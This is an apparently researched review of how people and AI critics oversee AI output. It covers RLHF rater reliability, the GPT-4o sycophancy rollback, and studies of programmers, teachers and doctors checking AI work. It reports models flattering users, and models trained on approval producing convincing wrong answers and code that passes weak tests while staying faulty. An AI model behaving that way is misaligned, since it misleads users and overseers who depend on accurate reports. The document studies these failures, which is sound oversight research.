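McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a similar critic for code, called CriticGPT. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the example of a program that should accept only files in the folder "/safedir" and checks whether a file's path begins with that name. CriticGPT flagged that someone could get round this check with a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2". A reviewer could easily miss this flaw but can quickly confirm it after reading the criticism.

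The critic found more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. However, it reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer that did not exist.

McAleese and colleagues also report that people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving errors that models had made naturally. In a similar comparison described by OpenAI, a second reviewer preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to those by a person alone more than 60% of the time. Both figures are preference ratings, and reviewers can prefer a critique because it is longer or better written.

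For AI judges, a single critique can be nearly as useful as a full debate. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as it did without a critic. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

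In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. A person who repeats a critic's objection without testing it would presumably gain just as little.

### How many warnings are false

False alarms take up more of a reviewer's attention as the candidates improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of flawed candidates and 20% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 candidates are flawed, it raises 16 true alarms and 16 false ones. If a better model produces only two flawed candidates in 100, the same critic raises about 20 false alarms and fewer than two true ones. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing its objections may also dismiss the rare true one.

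Published research papers are hard for AI critics to check. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a test by Son and colleagues (2025), who had models look for 91 confirmed errors in 83 papers. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and no more than 6.1% of any model's objections were correct by the test's standard. Those models are more than a year old, and current ones may do much better.

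Developers can reduce false alarms by making a critic less likely to object. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the education company MagicSchool uses AI evaluators to flag its chatbots' failures for human analysts. At first only 0.6% of the flags were correct, so an analyst had to read about 170 to find one real failure. The company softened the criteria, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and raised a flag only when an evaluator found a failure in every repeated run. The share of correct flags rose to 49%.

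The evaluators still caught every case in a test set of severe failures, but the researchers had designed those cases to be unambiguous. Requiring every run to agree could more easily cause an evaluator to miss a subtle flaw, because only some runs might detect it.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Critiques and debates combine evidence with an opinion about what it means. *Human-AI Complementarity* tests the two separately, in experiments where people fact-checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker could supply search results, quotations from sources, its reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. The researchers compared nine forms of help, including a one-round debate in which people saw a case for the sentence and a case against it.

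The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. Its own verdict was right on 60.5% of them.

| Help shown | People's accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | People's accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
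| One-round debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but led them to follow it when it was wrong. The debate prevented this overreliance but had no other benefit, and the researchers suggest that people may have ignored it.

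In the same study, combining the AI's verdicts with people's was more accurate than simply following the AI, which was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and used a majority vote of several people on the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. With the search results and quotations, the majority was right on 84.5% of those 280, 24 points more than the AI. This raised overall accuracy by about 3.5 points, to 91.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off for confidence using the same sentences.

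The benefit of showing evidence did not last. With practice, people's unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, search results and quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than they were without help.

Xu and colleagues tried dividing the work this way across a wider range of tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, barely more than the 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

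On 122 items where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation. This was about the same as the AI's own accuracy of 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right and 5.3 points on items it got wrong, and the second gain was not statistically significant. In the tasks that asked whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted whether its verdicts were right no better than chance.

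## What people reward when they compare outputs for training

When raters compare outputs for an AI developer and choose a flawed one, they help shape the answers the model later gives everyone, whereas a person who makes the same mistake in their own work usually harms only that work. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses thousands of raters' choices to build a way of scoring outputs, then trains a model to earn high scores.

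### How choices become training

Raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. The developer then fits a reward model to these choices, typically a language model adapted to give any answer a numerical score. The developer then trains the AI to produce answers with higher scores, while limiting how far it drifts from its original behaviour.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links scores to choices:

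probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability that a rater chooses A over B is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The reward model is fitted by finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the probabilities. Like a single preference, a high score doesn't show that an answer is fit to use.

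Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the agreeing answer a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers have another, then

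odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × lead)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A model that agreed half the time before training will agree 60% of the time if β is 1 and 88% of the time if β is 5. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief changes little. With β at 5, its rate of agreement would rise from 0.1% to 0.8%.

A few decisive judgements can outweigh many mild ones, because the formula gives a lopsided result much more weight than a close one. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and the correcting answer 95% of the time in the tenth. The correcting answers still end up with a slightly higher average score.

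### How often raters agree

Raters often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two public collections of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*. In 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a clear preference. Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the four people who judged each MultiPref pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

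Other collections look more consistent, partly because researchers filter out disagreement. When Wang and colleagues asked HelpSteer2's raters directly which answer they preferred, agreement was 0.49. They then kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or cancelled out. This removed about three in ten pairs and raised agreement to 0.88. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports 0.89 after similar filtering. *TaP* (2025) reports that human raters gave the same verdict on nearly 80% of pairs, and cites 60% to 75% for comparison.

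High agreement does not show that the raters were right. If three programmers all prefer the short averaging function because none of them thinks of an empty list, they agree perfectly on the version that crashes. Filtering can make this worse. If a fourth rater notices the crash and strongly prefers a longer version, keeping the three most similar ratings discards the only correct rating.

In the samples of disagreements that Zhang and colleagues read, errors played a part in only 14% of those from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Differences in length played a part in 38% and 44%, and unclear requests in about a fifth. These figures leave out errors that every rater missed, since those cause no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models clearly favored one answer even when raters were split, so a model trained on those scores would learn one side's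 taste as if everyone shared it.

Ordinary raters can also interpret an answer differently from experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found the reply dismissive, at least one crowd rater thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. Because a single differing rater was enough for a conversation to count, this figure overstates how often the crowd as a whole was wrong.

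### Confident, long and tidy answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the classic evidence that style hides errors. One group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in AI outputs, and another gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although a false answer can do more harm than no answer.

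The researchers then instructed the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of outputs themselves. Crowdworkers missed many of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more in assertive outputs. Overall scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, though this may partly be because people judged good answers to be more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the outputs, so their error counts are not entirely independent evidence. The models are also long out of date, but the weakness is in the readers, and newer models write at least as fluently.

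Length has a less consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier findings that raters favour long answers on average, but they found in their own analysis that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Raters may choose a long answer because it contains more useful information or because it looks thorough.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested how the length of an AI's output affects people's ability to notice errors in it. They showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning questions, each with an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion generated by GPT-5, and asked them to judge whether each output was correct. In seven of the outputs, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning intact.

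| Length of output | Wrong outputs caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13% to 42% |
| Medium | 54% | 36% to 71% |
| Long | 31% | 17% to 49% |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot". The evidence is thin, because the three groups contained only seven wrong outputs in total, and the errors in the medium-length ones may have been easier to see. The low overall detection rate is more striking, since random guessing would have caught half the errors and readers could have found them by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning just above it. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Participants judged one output at a time, so the experiment doesn't show which length would win a comparison.

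Formatting also played a part in 20% of MultiPref's disagreements and 32% of HelpSteer2's, often because raters disagreed about whether an answer needed headings or lists. Developers sometimes ask raters to consider formatting. Under the instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, people rating code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. Both improve a program, but they are much easier for a rater to spot than a hidden bug.

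### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origins in HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic used in training. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and calculated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

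Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose between two replies to a user who held a misconception, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that agreed convincingly. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the false reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false reply as the most highly rated of 4,096 attempts, and the crowdworkers could not look anything up.

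A much larger analysis suggests that raters favor agreement less than these results imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how strongly answers endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. They compared HH-RLHF with data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people enter a request and vote for one of two models' answers, and with Community Alignment, which contains ratings by people in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

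| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people are often right, and a good answer agrees with them when they are. Chatbot Arena is the exception, since the gap there was widest for moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. A typical case might be a user who wants to hear that they behaved well in a quarrel. Some of these categories may have contained little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

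One possible explanation, suggested by Shapira and colleagues, is that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more because they share any misconception the prompt contains. Voters on Chatbot Arena do write their own prompts. But the three collections also differ in their models, topics and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

Even when the average preference is weak, training can push the wrong way on many prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 answers that gave in and 64 that didn't. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, public reward models gave a higher average score to the answers that endorsed the error. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of several answers on those prompts, sycophancy increased with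 the number of answers they chose from. On the remaining prompts, it decreased.

Raters contribute to the problem, but so can the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement in 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised it by about seven percentage points.

### Leaderboards built from votes

Chatbot Arena's votes also produce a public ranking of models. When the two answers in the sample differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time (28.4 out of every 48.2 such comparisons). Its lead was wider when more was at stake for the user, at 16.3 points compared with 7.8 when little was. Some of the more agreeable answers deserved to win, but a developer could probably still climb the ranking somewhat by making a model more agreeable without making it more accurate.

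A ranking like this measures what its voters prefer, and they may spend only a minute on a vote. It can help a company learn which model people will enjoy using, but it is much weaker evidence about which model gives sound medical or legal advice, since most voters can't check the advice.

### Training that made errors harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors more convincing. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from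 before and after training without knowing which was which.

The researchers trained the question-answering model once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one that had learned from people's judgements of arguments about such passages. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

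| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Human judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged right | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

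People were at least as careful after the models were trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote. In one example, such a program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's faulty program passed 58.3% but typically failed the first test an evaluator tried.

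In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the set-up. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and its reward could not depend on correctness, so it could only learn to sound correct. In programming, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

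Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the Arena reward, giving both models the full passage, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. The original researchers told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

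The objection greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't explain why evaluators who had the passage in front of them still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less. The experiments suggest that approval becomes dangerous as a training signal when whoever gives it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

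### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably added to the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable answers, but it did not publish an experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes.

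Before the release, the model's results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because the training had used the same kind of approval, a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would pass such tests easily.

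Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody formally reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against favourable numbers. It went with the numbers and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

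The update went out on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and it began restoring the old version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests looked good. Before the release, experienced testers who had spent a long time with the model had noticed something wrong. Users who rated single answers had no reason to object, because flattery may look like a fault only after many replies.

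### Better raters, separate scores and automatic checks

Developers have tried to improve the ratings by hiring people who know the subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* used raters with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code, let them search the web, and asked each for a short written reason. Reward models trained on its 40,476 comparisons chose correctly 73.7% of the time on JudgeBench, which tests how well AI judges compare answers. That was about ten points better than earlier reward models. Expertise helps raters recognise errors but doesn't give them time to look for them, and the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew the programming language well. AI critiques can point such raters to possible errors, though some will be false alarms.

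Raters can also score correctness separately, so that an answer's charm can't make up for its being false. HelpSteer2's raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on all five scores did slightly worse on a standard benchmark than one trained on helpfulness alone (92.4 versus 93.0), though only part of that benchmark tests whether a reward model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

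Scoring each quality separately also works only if raters can judge one quality without being swayed by the others. Hosking and colleagues gave raters some answers that belonged to a different request. These answers were no less factual than the others, but raters marked them as containing more factual errors, apparently because they had already formed a poor opinion of them. Zhang and colleagues note earlier evidence that a rater's scores for correctness and overall quality match almost perfectly. That could mean raters care a great deal about correctness, or that they assume an answer they like is correct.

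Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of the raters, by subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the example with a lead of 0.41 points, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias exactly and leave the model no more sycophantic than before training. They did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and also needs to know which beliefs are false, and that knowledge is missing for questions that raters find hard.

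When a computer can check the answer, developers don't need raters' opinions. They can reward a model for a correct final answer in mathematics or for a program that passes its tests, regardless of style. But the check has to cover what matters. Wen and colleagues also trained their programming model with an automatic check, which used only two simple tests per problem, so many faulty programs could pass.

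Many requests have no such check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives the example of writing an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can mark as right or wrong. When the paper appeared in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to rate their models' answers.

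## How professionals choose and check AI output at work

AI companies pay raters to compare answers, but professionals compare them only as part of doing their own work. Professionals usually know the subject and face the consequences of a bad choice, so one might expect them to choose carefully. Programmers provide the most direct evidence, because their tools can record every suggestion they accept.

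### Two completions in a code editor

For *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) offered programmers a free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. As they typed, it showed two possible continuations of the code, one above the other, each from a different model. They could press Tab to accept the upper one, press Shift+Tab to accept the lower, or keep typing if they wanted neither. In three months, 1,642 people received more than 4.5 million suggestions and made 11,604 choices.

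Chi and colleagues report in their appendix that people chose the upper completion 86% of the time, although the extension put the two in random order, so the upper ones should have been no better on average. This casts doubt on their interpretation that people considered both completions, which they base on the median choice time of 7 seconds. Position had a much weaker effect in the swap tests, where people's only task was to compare the answers.

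By a rough estimate, people compared the two completions in only 28% of choices. This assumes that people who compared them chose each position equally often. The lower completion was chosen 14% of the time, so people would have compared the two and chosen the upper one another 14% of the time. In the remaining 72% of choices, they would have taken the upper completion because it was on top.

They seem to have read before pressing Tab, since they took a median of 6 seconds to choose the upper completion and 9 to choose the lower one. When they chose the lower completion, they also took longer if the two were more alike, as one would expect if they were looking for differences. Choices of the upper one showed no such pattern. Most people probably read the upper completion, found it good enough and never studied the other, so they were in effect approving a single output.

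The random order kept the comparison between the models fair. Even so, their ranking correlated at only 0.1 or lower with most standard coding benchmarks, which run programs against tests, and at 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena. Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the more realistic tasks in their data. Programmers may also have rewarded something other than correctness, but a correlation across at most ten models is too imprecise to show whether either explanation is right.

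### Using only the second choices

In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used the Copilot Arena records to test whether AI judges can predict which code developers prefer. They kept only the cases where the developer accepted the second completion, since people may accept the first without looking properly at the alternative. By that standard, about six in seven of the recorded choices are poor evidence that the developer compared the two completions.

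They also checked whether other people would have made the same choice. A majority of their annotators agreed with the original developer on 25 of 30 completions, 20 of 30 edits that developers had requested in words, and 21 of 30 answers to programming questions in a chat. With so few examples, the true rate for edits could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%, and chance agreement would be 50%. The rate for completions may be higher partly because the filtering had removed the least considered choices.

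The AI judges did worse, with the best matching the developer's choice on 61% of completions. Compared with developers, the judges gave more weight to whether a completion's logic fitted the task and less to whether the code was explicit and clear. Mittal and colleagues treat the developers' choices as the standard and count the difference as a bias in the judges. When the aim is oversight, the developers could equally be at fault, and the data don't record whether the version they chose worked.

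### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers favoured the first suggestion before Copilot Arena existed. When GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was new, researchers watched 20 programmers use it on set tasks. The tool could list several suggestions in a separate panel. Some of the programmers believed the list was ranked, with the suggestion closest to what they wanted at the top. One read the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest for a version that fixed the first one's mistakes.

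Others treated repetition across suggestions as a sign of Copilot's confidence. One programmer, who had never used a certain Python library for network connections, saw several suggestions call the same method and accepted one because Copilot seemed to have "seen this pattern enough". Someone new to a library would have trouble noticing a mistake that every suggestion shared.

Programmers who already knew what they wanted hardly read the suggestions. They looked for an expected function name or a loop of the right shape and rejected code that lacked it. This works well for spotting code that does the wrong thing altogether, but not for noticing a missing check that the programmer hasn't thought of. The tool sometimes supplied such a check. One participant saw a suggestion that tested whether two users of a chat program were different people, and said they probably wouldn't have remembered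 to include that test.

Programmers can accept a suggestion quickly without being careless, because they can check the code afterwards. In another early study, 21 programmers watched recordings of their own sessions with Copilot and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. Sometimes they had accepted a suggestion without fully checking it, meaning to come back to it. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. Some people accept code as a starting point, so an edit doesn't prove that the suggestion was faulty, but the difference suggests that acceptances made before a full check were often provisional.

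In about half of the deferred cases, the programmer started checking right after accepting. When the researchers included this later work, the median time spent checking a deferred suggestion rose from 2 seconds to 6.5. The 6 seconds that Copilot Arena users spent on the upper completion may therefore leave out some of their checking. But if they check after choosing between two completions, the rejected one is no longer on the screen, so they can't look to it for hints about what the accepted one lacks.

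### Running the code

Reading code is a weak check on it, and running it takes effort. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge suggestions better when the editor runs the code for them. The study's editor showed the values each line of a program produced and updated them whenever the code changed. Eight participants used this editor. Another nine had the same suggestions but had to run the code themselves and add instructions to print any values they wanted to see. Most of the 17 were students.

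Each participant had ten minutes for each of two tasks, with five fixed suggestions per task. The first task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text, or the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five suggestions was correct. The second task was to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

All six failures to judge the suggestions properly occurred in the group without live values. In the letter task, three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One of them never ran it. The other two ran only one suggestion, on the text supplied, and didn't notice that two pairs were tied. One of these two had relied on a code comment that wrongly described ties as being settled alphabetically. In the dog task, three people ran out of time before they had worked out which suggestions were right.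 One had tested all five but lost track of the results, saying "I forgot which ones looked decent."

Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that easier checking prevents both overreliance and underreliance. Their study is too small to establish that, because chance could easily produce three failures in one group and none in the other (p = 0.21 for each task). How people found the flaw is more informative. Five of the eight people with live values discovered the tie by looking at values from the middle of the program, compared with one person in the other group. In the dog task, people with live values also spent 14% of their time reading the suggestions, compared with 30% for the other group.

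The letter task is a rare test of what people do when every suggestion is bad. Of the 16 participants who didn't write the program from scratch, 13 found the flaw. That is a good result, but they had a test input and ten minutes to spend on this task alone. The most common qualities participants said they had looked for in a suggestion were that it was short or readable, which 10 of all 17 mentioned. Someone choosing by those qualities would also pick the averaging function that crashes.

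Some participants complained that the five suggested programs were hard to tell apart by reading. Running them revealed more, because on the supplied text some gave a different answer from the one three people accepted. The models that produced them are long out of date, but a programmer can compare the results of newer models' programs in the same way.

### Choosing among whole attempts

Newer tools such as Codex and Cursor can make several attempts at a task, and the programmer compares finished changes to a project instead of suggestions for the next few lines of code.

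The examples that Mittal and colleagues collected suggest that chat answers are much harder to compare than code completions. The median completion was 108 characters long, and the two options typically differed by five lines. The median chat answer was 5,491 characters long, and the code in the two answers typically differed by 123 lines. Stopping at the first acceptable attempt saves far more reading with answers that long than it did in Copilot Arena, so the temptation to stop is probably stronger.

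A finished attempt is easier to run than a fragment. A programmer with four attempts can run them all on the same tests and the same unusual inputs, such as an empty list. If the results differ, either one attempt is wrong or the request was unclear. Comparing results this way takes little more effort for long programs than for short ones. It can't reveal a flaw that all four attempts share, and somebody has to think of the unusual inputs. If the tool recommends an attempt, running the tests before reading the recommendation would also reduce the risk of anchoring.

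### Teachers with the answer in front of them

Many professionals see only one AI output and must accept, change or reject it. Researchers can plant an error in that output and see who corrects it, which they can't do with the records from Copilot Arena.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's five answers to an exercise in their subject, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved a mark of 8, and the other half saw only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

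| Proposed mark | Deserved mark | Teachers' average error, "colleague" | Teachers' average error, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues found that when the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points (22%), after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points (14%). When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the margin of error includes an effect of 0.30 points.

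The errors under both labels are more striking than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been off by 3 points. On average, the teachers corrected about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one, even though they could find the deserved mark by counting ticks. Some may have noticed the lenient error but chosen not to give a pupil 2 out of 10, so the lenient figures probably reflect kindness as well as inattention.

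The evidence is weak for Goulas and colleagues' suggestion that teachers read harshness as a sign of a competent AI. Teachers answered the questions about the grader only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. They were also generally unwilling to let an AI grade pupils, though this scepticism evidently didn't make them check this mark more closely.

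The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Teachers may take more care over real marks, since no pupil depended on the outcome and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, but in real marking they wouldn't have a list of which answers are right.

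### Doctors and drafted replies

Doctors in some American health systems can have an AI draft their replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 such messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

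According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. If both ranges describe results for individual drafts, 7 to 9 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. Editing shows that a doctor read the draft, but the doctor may have improved the tone and missed the mistake. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

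Doctors seem less accepting of AI drafts in practice than in simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025, and reports that in live trials doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they sent. A doctor in a simulation has to deal with each draft, but a busy doctor at work can choose to ignore it and write their own reply. This selection probably removes many obviously poor drafts, leaving those that look right, in which subtle flaws are hardest to see.

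AI drafts still have many problems for doctors to catch. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that Dartmouth University researchers used 146,000 real conversations with patients to compare AI drafts with what doctors would write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The analysis covered only the drafts, so it doesn't show how many inaccuracies a doctor would have removed.

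Medical professionals also make the opposite mistake of giving AI too little weight. In an earlier experiment described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, radiologists underweighted an AI's predictions and so gained less from them than they could have. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although a radiologist and an AI that study the same image can be misled by the same shadow.

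### What usage records leave out

The teacher and doctor experiments could measure errors because the researchers knew where the errors were. Employers and toolmakers usually have only a log of what people accepted, which makes it hard to tell why people didn't accept the rest. Copilot Arena recorded one choice for about every 390 suggestions it served. Some of the others were deliberate rejections, but programmers who kept typing may never have looked at the suggestions. People were also less likely to accept either completion when the pair took longer to appear, though the delay had nothing to do with whether the code was right.

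Whether an AI suggestion is accepted depends heavily on the person reviewing it. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions logged at a large technology company and built a model that predicts, before a suggestion appears, whether the developer will accept it. The model was right 92% of the time on a balanced set of accepted and rejected suggestions. The version of the editor and the share of earlier suggestions that the developer had accepted were among its most important inputs.

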